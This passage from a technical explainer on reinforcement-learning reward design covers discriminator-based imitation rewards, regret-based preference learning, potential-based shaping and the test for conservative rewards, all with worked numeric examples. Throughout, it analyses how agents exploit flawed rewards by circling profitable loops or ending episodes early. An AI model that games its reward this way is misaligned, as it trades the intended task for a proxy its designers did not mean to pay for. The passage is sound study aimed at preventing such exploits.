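A lap between states 1 and 2 therefore earns 0.69, so the loop is profitable. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78, and the route with the detour has a return of 2.44. At this γ, the expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for going from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, but it is 63%. With these rewards, the expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

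Retraining the classifier as the agent improves does not solve this. If the agent copied the expert exactly, D would be 1/2 for both of the expert's steps, and each would earn 0.69. Going back would still carry no penalty, because this formula never gives a negative reward. The agent could earn more by adding a lap, so it has an incentive to stop copying the expert.

With log D, the agent has the opposite incentive. The reward is negative at every step, so the agent can increase its return by ending the episode. Suppose a walking robot imitates its expert well enough for D to be 1/2 at every step. If it keeps walking forever at γ = 0.99, its return is about −69. If it instead falls over and ends the episode in one step, the fall might look so unlike the expert that D is only 0.01, but its return is still only about −4.6.

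The formula that allows both positive and negative rewards can fail in a similar way. Early in training, the classifier easily recognizes the agent's clumsy transitions, so most rewards are negative. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

A reward with a fixed sign can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested −log(1 − D) with an untrained classifier whose output was always 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The agent controlled a simulated one-legged robot in a task that gives a bonus for staying up. Without using any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained by behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward captures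 what the expert was doing.

The same formula did badly on tasks that call for speed. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The agent completely failed to match human performance when trained with 600 human demonstrations and an ordinary trained classifier.

The underlying mistake is that these methods give a reward of 0 in the absorbing state at the end of the episode, as one would with a hand-written reward function. But in a reward function built from D, 0 is the lowest possible reward under −log(1 − D) and the highest under log D, so it is not neutral.

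Kostrikov and colleagues therefore also learn a reward for the absorbing state. They extend every finished expert and agent trajectory with transitions from the absorbing state to itself, which the classifier scores like any other transitions. If the learned reward there is r_end, ending the episode adds γr_end / (1 − γ) to the return from the last step.

In the example with two states and a goal, an agent that matches the expert now earns 0.69 on every step after finishing. Going back and forth earns 0.69 only on every second step, so finishing is better. For the walking robot, the expert rarely ends up in the absorbing state, so D is low there and the agent can no longer escape negative rewards by falling over. With this change, the agent controlling the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

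Knox and Stone had suggested a positive reward in the absorbing state for human feedback but did not test it. As in their continuing task, the loop between states 1 and 2 still has a positive total reward, but the agent no longer has an incentive to repeat it because finishing earns more.

### Preferences that measure regret

Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people comparing two clips prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people more often judge clips by how good the decisions in them are.

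On the four-cell track with a reward of −1 for every move and no discounting, one clip shows the agent going from cell 1 to cell 3, and another shows it going from cell 3 to cell 1. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will be evenly split. But most people would surely prefer the clip in which the agent moves toward the finish.

The clips differ in regret, which is how much the agent's decisions lower the best return it could have had. From cell 1, the best possible return is −3. An agent that moves from there to cell 3 receives a reward of −2 and needs one more move, for a total of −3, so its regret is 0. From cell 3, the best possible return is −1. An agent that moves back to cell 1 receives a reward of −2 and needs three more moves, for a total of −5, so its regret is 4.

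The regret of a single action with its sign reversed is called the advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return from s if the agent takes action a first. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. On this track, every move to the right has an advantage of 0. Moving left from cell 2 or 3 has an advantage of −2, and bumping against the wall in cell 1 has an advantage of −1.

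If people choose by regret, the usual fitting procedure estimates advantages. Developers then treat these estimates as rewards and train an agent to maximize their sum.

Using exact advantages as rewards does no harm. No transition has a reward above 0, so no loop can accumulate positive reward. The highest possible return from every state is 0, and an agent achieves it by always choosing an action with an advantage of 0. Knox and colleagues prove that the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward function, whatever discount factor the agent uses with the advantages.

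Fitted advantages contain errors, and in some tasks small errors are enough to make a loop rewarding. If every action has one certain outcome and γ = 1, the advantage of a transition from s to s' equals r + V*(s') − V*(s), where r is its true reward. Around a loop the V* terms cancel, so the advantages add up to the loop's true total reward. Pacing on this track has a true total of −2 per lap, so the errors would have to average more than +1 per move to make the fitted total positive. If each move had a reward of −0.01 instead, average errors just above +0.01 would be enough.

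A constant added to the reward for every transition cannot be detected from comparisons of equally long clips, so these comparisons do not keep the best action's learned value at 0. Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes, where this error is harmless, but it matters in tasks where the agent can affect when the episode ends.

Knox and colleagues measured the effect in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. A program generated the preferences according to regret. In each run, they compared two agents. One took the action with the highest learned value in each state, and the other maximized the undiscounted sum of those values.

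The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the total for the loop with the highest total reward correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of them. If that total is positive, an agent that maximizes the sum of rewards will never end the episode. If it is negative, the agent will always end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

So the mistake made a difference in about 7% of runs, all of them on very small tasks with at most 1,000 preferences. Knox and colleagues also assume that people choose by regret, based on a 2022 study in which regret predicted human choices better than total reward did.

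Letting clips continue past the end of an episode can reduce the error. The agent then stays in the absorbing state, where the reward is 0 by definition, so a constant added to all the other transitions no longer cancels out when one clip spends more steps there than the other. In tests on 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that the learned function still often gives the agent an arbitrary reason to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

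A more drastic correction is to subtract the highest learned value in each state from all the values in that state. The best action in each state then has a value of 0, so no loop can yield a positive total reward. In the 90 grid worlds, this removed every difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it could change which policy is best if people had in fact chosen by total reward.

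They consider it simpler and more efficient to use the learned values directly, by taking the best action in each state without summing values over future steps. In their view, the developers of ChatGPT and similar chat models did something close to this. The developers fitted a score to people's preferences between whole responses and trained the model to maximize the score of each response by itself, which amounts to setting γ to 0 from one turn of a conversation to the next. That choice is correct if the scores are advantages, but hard to justify if they are rewards, because a good response might lead to a worse conversation later.

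It also means repeating a sequence of turns can't increase the total reward. Developers lose this protection if they add up learned scores over several turns, or over the steps of a single answer, as some do with process reward models.

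## Potential-based rewards: the theorem and its conditions

The faulty bonus in the ring of four states paid for each step towards state 4 but took nothing back when the agent returned to state 1. A designer can close this gap by attaching numbers to states instead of moves. Each state s gets a potential Φ(s), a rough score for how promising the state is, and the agent earns the change in potential:

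F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for moving to a state with higher potential and penalizes it for moving back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding such a reward to any base reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The result holds even when the potential is poorly chosen, though learning may be slower.

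### The ring repaired

Suppose states 1 to 4 have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

| Move | Base reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 (each) | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4→1 | −1 | −9 | −10 |
| 4→goal | 100 | −9 | 91 |

A lap now totals −4, the sum of its four step penalties. The route from state 1 to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as with no shaping. The agent still gets the same immediate reward for each step forward as it did under the faulty bonus. The only difference is that it now loses 9 on leaving state 4, whichever way it goes.

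### Two proofs

The shorter proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so it cancels. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the trajectory ends in an absorbing state with a potential of 0, and it tends to zero if the trajectory runs forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent doesn't choose its starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

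If the cells of the four-cell track have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the three steps to the finish earn shaping rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and −2. Their discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0, so the direct run is still worth 0.81. Pacing between cells 1 and 2 forever was worth 2.63 under the naive bonus and is now worth 0.

The other proof, which Klassen sets out in his slides, uses the Bellman equation. This equation defines the best expected return from taking action a in state s in terms of the best returns one step later:

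Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the average:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

If we write Q'(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), this becomes

Q'(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max Q'(s', a')]

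which is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q' must give the best returns in that task. Every action available in a state has lost the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action is still the best. In state 4 of the ring, leaving is worth 100 and going round once more is worth 96. After shaping, the values are 91 and 87.

The same subtraction works for the value of any policy. A policy that falls 1 point short of the optimum in the shaped task therefore also falls 1 point short in the original task. This is useful because training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy.

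Without discounting, γᵀ doesn't shrink, so Klassen's version of the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state. The ring violates this assumption because an agent can circle it forever. The conclusion still holds for the ring, since the total reward for circling forever is negative infinity with or without the shaping.

### Loops that still have a positive sum

Bahrpeyma warns that a loop can earn shaping reward, though the theorem is commonly overstated as ruling this out. With γ below 1, the undiscounted shaping rewards around a loop add up to −(1 − γ) times the sum of the potentials of its states. This total is negative if the potentials are positive, but designers often use negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal, which make the total positive.

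Suppose the cells of the track have potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0. At γ = 0.9, an agent that bumps against the wall in cell 1 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 each time. Repeating this forever earns a discounted total of 3. Going straight to the finish also earns 3 in discounted shaping rewards, plus 0.81 from the base reward, so finishing is better by the same amount as without shaping. A search for loops with positive reward would wrongly flag this loop as a problem.

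Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that positive potentials have the opposite problem. From a state with a potential of 100, at γ = 0.99, the agent has to raise the potential by more than about 1.01 in one step to get a positive shaping reward. Any smaller improvement gets a negative one. These negative rewards don't affect which policy is optimal, but they can mislead an agent early in training.

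### The converse

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, in the sense that any other transformation may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Rescaling all rewards by a positive constant is a familiar exception.

Suppose a designer adds a reward F to a base reward R, knowing the states and actions but not the transition probabilities or R. If F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some R, the optimal policies for R + F differ from those for R. F may still be harmless in the designer's actual task.

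The proof constructs a task in which adding F to the base reward R changes the optimal policy. Suppose first that F depends on the action, so that two actions leading from s to s' earn different shaping rewards. In the constructed task, both actions always lead to s', and R favours the action with the lower shaping reward by half the difference between the two shaping rewards. That action is best under R, but the other is best under R + F.

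That leaves rewards that depend only on s and s'. Let z be an absorbing state, and define Φ(z) = 0 and Φ(s) = −F(s, z) for every other state. Moves straight into z then fit the potential-based formula automatically. If F isn't potential-based, some other move from s to s' must fail to fit, which means that

F(s, s') + γF(s', z) ≠ F(s, z)

In other words, going to z by way of s' earns a different amount of shaping reward from going there directly. If the transition probabilities let the agent take either route, and the route with less shaping reward has a base reward of half the difference, adding F again reverses which route is optimal.

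For example, the faulty bonus in the ring adds nothing for entering the goal, so Φ is 0 everywhere. The move from 1 to 2 doesn't fit this potential because the bonus adds 3 instead of 0. In the harmful task, an agent in state 1 can go directly to the goal for a base reward of 1.5 or go through state 2 for a base reward of 0. The bonus raises the detour's total to 3. This task has no loop, so using a potential prevents the bonus from rewarding pointless detours as well as laps.

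Knowing more about the task lets us identify other safe rewards. For example, the smaller bonus of 1 per forward step isn't potential-based but does no harm in the ring. Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a shaping reward can't change the optimal policy if its average is the same for every action in every state. This result applies to continuing tasks, and checking the condition requires the transition probabilities.

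*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a related way to change rewards without changing the value of an action. If an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, a designer can add 5 to the reward for reaching A and subtract 5 from the reward for reaching B, because the changes cancel on average. But if the true probabilities are 60% and 40%, the action gains 1 on average, which may be enough to change the agent's choice.

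Skalse and colleagues also define the widest class of reward changes that keep a given set of actions optimal. Within this class, the designer can penalize every other action as heavily as they like. However, a designer who already knows the optimal actions has little need for reinforcement learning. Jenner and colleagues proved that knowing only which transitions are possible often gives the designer no extra freedom to change the reward.

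### When the discount factors differ

The γ in the shaping formula must be the same discount factor the agent uses. Parr notes that people sometimes omit γ and use Φ(s') − Φ(s).

If the shaping reward on the track with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0 is the undiscounted difference in potential, an agent that discounts at 0.9 does better by looping. The direct run returns 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09, because the last step earns 1 from the base reward and loses 2 from the shaping. Walking to cell 3 and then pacing between cells 3 and 2 forever returns about 1.47, so the optimal policy never finishes.

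The shaping rewards around every loop on this track sum to zero before discounting. The agent still gains because it receives each +1 one step before the matching −1, and discounting shrinks the later penalty. Leaving out γ has the same effect as adding a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s') to a correct potential-based reward, so the agent is rewarded for spending time in states with high potential.

Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't solve the problem. At γ = 0.99, the reward per step for pacing is only a tenth as large, but the agent values it for much longer. Pacing is therefore worth about 1.50, more than the roughly 1.01 for finishing.

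If the shaping formula uses a discount factor g and the agent uses γ, the leftover reward is (g − γ)Φ(s') per step. A developer who adjusts the agent's discount factor during tuning has to make the same change in the shaping formula.

### Potentials that grow too fast

In a task with finitely many states, every potential is bounded. With infinitely many states, a potential can grow so fast that the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, despite the discounting.

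In an example from Jenner and colleagues, an agent starts at 0 on the integer line, goes left or right, and then has to keep moving in that direction forever. Because only one route leads to each number, any reward function on this line is potential-based, including rewards that plainly favour one direction.

For instance, suppose γ is 0.5 and the shaping reward is 1 for every step on the right and 0 on the left. The potentials 0, 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on produce exactly these rewards, since 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 and 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 2 for going right and 0 for going left. If the only base reward is 1 for choosing left, the shaping changes the optimal choice from left to right.

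This problem arises when the potential grows by a factor of about 1/γ or more at each step. A potential that rises by 1 per step is also unbounded, but its discounted value still goes to zero for any γ below 1.

### Exits need a potential of zero

Suppose an agent stands next to two exits with rewards of 10 and 8, and there is no discounting. The potential is 0 at the agent's current state and at the better exit, but 5 at the worse exit. With the shaping reward added, the worse exit gives a total reward of 8 + 5 = 13, so the agent prefers it to the better exit, which still gives 10. This happens because the final potential does not cancel in the telescoping sum, and it depends on which exit the agent chooses.

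Ng, Harada and Russell had required that an agent earn no shaping reward once it is in an absorbing state. Grześ showed that this isn't enough, because the potential of that state affects the reward for entering it. In his example, one absorbing state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent chooses the first at any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

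Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this fails too. Suppose a corridor with a potential of 5 leads to the worse exit. The agent gets 5 for entering the corridor, and without a shaping reward on the last step, that 5 is never subtracted, so the exit is again worth 13. If the exit has a potential of 0, the last step has a shaping reward of −5, and the total is 8, as it should be.

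Grześ found one exception: if γ is 1 and every run ends, all exits can share any single potential, because every run then gains the same amount. In Klassen's slides, the goal in the ring has a potential of 9, which raises the return of the direct route to 106 but does no harm.

With discounting, or if the agent can avoid finishing, even a shared potential matters. This explains why a uniform bonus is harmless in a continuing task but not in one that ends. As Müller and Kudenko observe, adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. The extra 0.2 per step that made wandering better than finishing on the track corresponds to a potential of −2 at γ = 0.9. But the finish must have a potential of 0, so the step into it should earn a bonus of 2 instead of 0.2. With this correction, the direct run is worth 2.81 and wandering is worth 2, so finishing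 is ahead by 0.81, as it was before the bonus was added.

Time limits also create exits. On the track with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0, with no discounting and a limit of 10 steps, an agent that moves back and forth and is in cell 3 when time runs out has collected 2, while finishing earns only 1. The potential must therefore count as 0 wherever a run stops, even if that cell keeps its usual potential at all other times.

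In a game with several agents, the wrong potential in the final state can make a bad outcome stable. Grześ considers a two-step game in which two agents can earn 10 by coordinating, lose 10 by failing to, or take a safe 9. If the state where they lose 10 has a large enough potential, going there becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

Setting final potentials to zero also means that, if only reaching the goal is rewarded, every run that starts in the same place and misses the goal gets the same total reward, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end of runs, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

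Negative potentials can even produce a positive shaping reward for failure. Parr suggests that an agent balancing a pole on a cart could have a potential of minus the pole's angle from upright. If a crash ends the episode, the crashed state has a potential of 0, so the final step gives back whatever shaping reward the agent lost as the pole tilted. This cancels out over the whole episode, but when the agent is just starting to learn, the positive reward can encourage it to crash, and only the base reward's penalty counteracts that.

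Current systems still rely on the potential being zero in terminal states. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the potential comes from a model's judgements of images, and those judgements may be wrong. The method can tolerate such errors because the theorem holds for any potential that meets this condition.

### The same effect as different initial values

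Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that some learning algorithms can get the same benefit with no shaping reward at all. The main example is Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After a transition with reward r, it moves the estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

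Wiewiora compared two learners that go through the same transitions and proved that they always make the same changes to their tables of estimates. One learner receives the shaping reward on top of the base reward and starts with every estimate at 0. The other receives only the base reward but starts with every estimate for state s at Φ(s).

The second learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s') in the next state and by Φ(s) in the current one, so its error contains an extra γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which equals the shaping reward the first learner receives. After each update the two tables still differ by Φ(s), so the same argument applies to the next transition.

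On the track with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0, suppose both learners step from cell 2 to cell 3 at γ = 0.9 and correct half of the error. The shaped learner gets a reward of 0.8 and raises its estimate from 0 to 0.4. The other learner gets no reward, but its discounted estimate for cell 3 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it raises its estimate for cell 2 from 1 to 1.4.

The two also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Almost all common rules for choosing actions do this, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, or occasionally trying a random one instead. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to similar methods.

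The potential is therefore a first guess at how much each state is worth. It steers early exploration, and its influence fades as experience corrects the estimates. This also explains why a bad potential can't spoil the final policy, because with enough exploration and a suitably decreasing learning rate, Q-learning reaches the right values from any starting point. The rule about exits makes sense too, since an absorbing state is worth exactly 0 and its potential should be the same.

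In these algorithms, potential-based shaping amounts to following Sutton and Barto's advice to keep prior knowledge out of the reward, although it appears to do the opposite.

The ideal potential is V*(s), the best expected return from each state. It makes the shaped value of every state 0, so a planning method that starts from zeros finishes after one round of updates, as Parr notes. If each action has only one possible outcome, the shaped rewards are the advantages from the previous section.

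Designers can only approximate V*. In one of the original experiments, an agent on a grid loses 1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. As the potential, Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total reward for the remaining steps. In another version, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order. The potential then also depends on how many flags it has collected, so the state has to include that number.

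Even a perfect potential may help little if the learner's other starting values are badly chosen. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the optimal value function, V*, as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. If the estimates start too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it has to try them all. If they start too low, the first mediocre action it tries ends up with a higher estimate than the untried ones, so the agent keeps choosing it.

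Model-based learners provide further evidence that potential-based rewards help by guiding exploration. The R-max algorithm builds a model of its environment, plans with it, and treats unfamiliar states as highly valuable until it has visited them often enough. Grześ showed that only the potentials of these unfamiliar states affect its plans.

For tasks with few states, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values directly and leaving the reward alone. This is harder with neural networks, because their initial outputs can't simply be set state by state, so a shaping reward may still be worthwhile. But Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the exact equivalence holds for them. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can noticeably improve learning with neural networks, although in theory it doesn't change the optimal policy.

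A potential also can't correct a faulty base reward. If the ring's faulty bonus were part of the base reward, a lap would earn 5, and no potential could change that, because without discounting its contributions around any loop sum to zero. The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the base reward's optimal policies, so it doesn't help when a learned base reward already favors going in circles.

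## Conservative rewards: path independence, its test and its price

A designer can write a shaping reward as a difference in potential, but a learned reward function comes out of training with no such formula. Jenner and colleagues use tools from physics to determine how much of a learned reward behaves like a difference in potential. Lifting a weight onto a shelf takes the same work against gravity by any route, and physicists call a force with this property conservative.

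### Same start, same return

A reward function is conservative if any two infinite trajectories that start in the same state have the same return. The definition assumes that γ is below 1, that rewards are bounded and that every state has at least one successor, possibly itself.

Potential-based rewards with a bounded potential meet this definition, because they give every infinite trajectory a return of −Φ(s₀). The reverse is also true. Given a conservative reward function, let Φ(s) be minus the return from state s. It doesn't matter which trajectory we use, since they all have the same return. For a transition from s to s' with reward r, the return from s is r plus γ times the return from s'. Hence

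−Φ(s) = r − γΦ(s'), or r = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

If every reward has magnitude at most C, every potential has magnitude at most C/(1 − γ). So a reward function is conservative exactly when it is potential-based with a bounded potential.

There is also a weaker version for finite trajectories. A reward function is finitely conservative if any two finite trajectories with the same start, end and number of steps have the same return. Every conservative reward function is finitely conservative, because we can attach the same endless continuation to both trajectories and then cancel its contribution to the returns.

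On the integer line from the previous section, the weaker property rules out no reward functions. There are never two different routes to compare, so every reward function has the property, even one that favours going right. Jenner and colleagues show that the two definitions agree if some state has a transition to itself and leads to every other state within a fixed number of steps.

### Two cases that look wrong

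Suppose γ is 0.9, the starting state has potential −10, and all other states have potential 0. Leaving the start earns 10 and returning earns 0.9 × (−10) = −9. A four-step loop therefore has an undiscounted sum of 1, which makes it profitable by definition, and a discounted total of 10 − 0.729 × 9 = 3.44.

But an agent that repeats the loop forever collects 3.44/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 10. An agent that leaves once and never returns also collects 10, all of it on the first step. Every other policy has the same return. The figure of 3.44 is misleading because it leaves out what the agent can still collect after the lap. The agent is back in a state from which it can expect another 10, which after discounting adds the missing 0.6561 × 10 ≈ 6.56.

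The uniform bonus from earlier sections is an even simpler case. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step makes every loop profitable, but it is conservative if episodes never end, because every trajectory then has a return of 10.

Once the agent can end the episode, the reward is no longer conservative. Stopping after three steps returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while continuing still returns 10. The same per-step reward can be conservative in one task and not in another, so an auditor has to know where episodes end.

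### What a designer has to know

Ng, Harada and Russell's converse theorem assumes that the designer can't rule out any transition, including jumps between distant states. Most designers can rule out some. Someone building a robot for a maze may not know where all the walls are, but knows that the robot can't jump across the maze.

Jenner and colleagues represent this knowledge as a graph of the transitions that might be possible. The graph has distinguishing actions if, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, there are two different actions that could lead to them, so the designer can't rule out that the agent controls which one it reaches. Under this much weaker assumption, conservative rewards are still the only ones that a designer can add to any base reward without changing the optimal policies.

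The proof starts from a base reward of 0 everywhere, under which all policies are optimal. If adding F never changes the optimal policies, all policies must also be optimal under F alone. For any two infinite trajectories from the same state, the distinguishing actions guarantee that there is a possible task in which the agent can follow either one with certainty. Both trajectories must then have the same return, so F is conservative.

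The assumption matters. Suppose an agent starts in a state with only one action, which leads randomly to state A or state B, where the agent stays. A reward of 5 for reaching A is not conservative, but it is harmless because the agent has no decision to make.

### The price is indifference

Jenner and colleagues prove that adding a reward function to a task's own reward preserves the optimal policies in every possible task exactly when the added function, used alone, makes all policies optimal. In any reachable state, all available actions then have the same value, so an agent trained only on such a reward has no reason to prefer one over another. A developer who made an entire learned reward function conservative in this way would remove the incentive to do the task along with the incentive to farm reward.

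Chen and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem. Their agents learn the task even though the incremental reward, apart from a penalty for errors, is a difference in potential, with progress as the potential.

Progress rewards can give some end states a higher total than others because the episodes are finite and the final potential isn't reset to zero. With no discounting, the rewards add up to the progress at the end minus the progress at the start. A run that completes everything earns 1. One that never gives a valid answer earns at most 1 minus the answer's share, or 0.8 if the answer is one of five equal subgoals. Every route to the same end state earns the same total, so the error penalty, which is not a difference in potential, has to discourage mistakes along the way.

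Chen and colleagues also prove that a progress reward has to take this form if loops are to earn exactly nothing. Let F(x, y) be the reward for a step on which progress goes from x to y. Three loops are enough for the proof:

1. Staying at 0 must earn nothing, so F(0, 0) = 0.
2. Going from 0 to x and back must earn nothing, so F(x, 0) = −F(0, x).
3. Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 must earn nothing, so F(x, y) = F(0, y) − F(0, x).

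The last equation is a difference in potential, with F(0, x) as the potential of progress level x.

This form also limits the damage from faulty estimates. If each estimate of progress is off by at most 0.1, the total progress reward for an episode is off by at most 0.2, however long the episode lasts. A reward equal to the estimated progress at each of 20 steps could be off by 2 in total. Errors in the middle of an episode cancel in the total, but they can still reward or penalize the wrong action during training.

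### Checking pairs of short paths

Nobody can compare all infinite trajectories, so Jenner and colleagues define a local test. A diamond is a pair of two-step paths with the same start and the same end. The curl is the difference between their returns:

curl = (r₁ + γr₂) − (r₃ + γr₄)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards on one path, and r₃ and r₄ are the rewards on the other. A conservative reward has zero curl on every diamond, so one nonzero value proves that a reward function isn't conservative.

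The bonus of 0.5 for each step right on the four-cell track fails this test. From cell 1, an agent can bump against the wall twice, or it can step right and come back. Both paths begin and end in cell 1, but the agent receives a total bonus of 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

In graph calculus without discounting, the curl is usually a sum around a triangle. This definition works for quantities that change sign when the direction of travel reverses. Rewards generally don't, since a step forward can earn 0.5 and the step back 0.

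Passing the test on every diamond proves that a reward is conservative only if the graph is diamond-complete, which means that any two transitions out of the same state can meet again one step later. Diamonds can then fill the gap between two infinite trajectories. Their discounted curls add up to the difference between the two returns, apart from a term at the far edge. Before discounting, that term grows at most linearly with the number of steps, so exponential discounting shrinks it to zero. If all the curls are zero, the two returns are therefore equal.

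A task is diamond-complete if the agent can undo every step immediately, because any two transitions from a state can then both lead straight back to it. Terminal states usually break the condition. In the ring of four states, the agent can go from state 4 to either state 1 or the goal, and no single further step brings those two paths together. In fact, no two different two-step paths in the ring share the same start and end. The curl test therefore has nothing to compare, and the ring's faulty bonus passes even though it makes each lap worth 5. An auditor who samples diamonds and finds no curl has learned little until they also check the shape of the graph.

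### Splitting a reward in two

A reward function that specifies a task cannot be conservative everywhere, so it is more useful to ask how much of a learned reward is potential-based and what remains after subtracting that part.

The divergence of a reward function at a state is the sum of the rewards on transitions out of the state, minus γ times the sum of the rewards on transitions into it. The auditor can weight some transitions more than others. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward function on a finite graph is the sum of a potential-based part and a part whose divergence is zero in every state. For given weights, the split is unique. It is a discounted version of the Hodge decomposition, a standard tool for analysing flows on graphs.

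Take a loop of three states with rewards of 4, 1 and 1, equal weights and γ = 1. Zero divergence means that each move must earn as much as the move before it, so the divergence-free part is the same on every move. The potential-based part has to sum to zero around the loop. Together, these conditions put the average reward, 2, on every move of the divergence-free part:

| Move | Reward | Potential-based part | Divergence-free part |
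|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2→3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3→1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Whole loop | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Potentials of 0, 2 and 1 produce the potential-based part.

Without discounting, differences in potential cancel around any loop, so a loop's total reward comes entirely from the divergence-free part. In the ring without its exit, that part is 1.25 on every move, the same average that Karp's formula gives. If the divergence-free part is zero everywhere, no loop is profitable.

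A nonzero divergence-free part is harder to interpret. If every move around a loop has a reward of −1, the divergence-free part is also −1 on every move, although an agent would lose reward by repeating the loop. The divergence-free part can also be nonzero in a graph with no loops, simply because one route is better than another. Suppose an agent can go from state 1 to state 4 through state 2, for a total reward of 3, or through state 3, for a total of 1. The divergence-free part is then 0.5 on each step of the better route and −0.5 on each step of the other.

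The split also doesn't show which move's reward is too high. Rewards of 1, 4 and 1 around the loop and rewards of 4, 1 and 1 both have a divergence-free part of 2 per move. And if the robot is supposed to patrol, 2 per move may be exactly what the designer wanted.

Discounting changes the result. At γ = 0.9, zero divergence requires each move to earn 0.9 times as much as the one before. After a full lap, every reward would have to equal 0.729 times itself. Only zero satisfies this, so the three-state loop has no divergence-free part. The loop still earns 6 per lap, but the agent has nowhere else to go, so each state has only one possible return.

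If the agent can also stay in state 1 for a reward of 0, the divergence-free part becomes 0.58, 0.52 and 0.47 for the three moves and −1.58 for staying. Going round forever from state 1 is then worth 5.30 and staying forever is worth −15.77, a difference of 21.07, the same as under the original rewards. With discounting, the divergence-free part preserves the differences between the agent's options but no longer gives the total for each loop. To look for profitable loops, an auditor should split the reward at γ = 1 and then calculate each loop's value at the agent's own discount factor.

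The calculation solves for one potential per state, so it suits small tasks. Jenner and colleagues extend the theory to continuous states, but choosing the weights becomes a problem there because equal weighting gives different answers depending on which coordinates describe the states.

### Measuring what remains

Removing the potential-based part also helps developers compare learned reward functions, because the training data may not determine that part. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under the usual model of noisy choices, even unlimited comparisons between whole trajectories can't reveal a potential that has the same value in every starting state. Two training runs could therefore produce reward functions that fit the same judgements equally well but assign different rewards to individual transitions.

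Jenner and colleagues show that the divergence-free part has the smallest weighted sum of squares of any reward function that can be produced by adding a potential-based reward to the original. It is also stable, in that a small error in the original reward function never causes a larger one in the divergence-free part.

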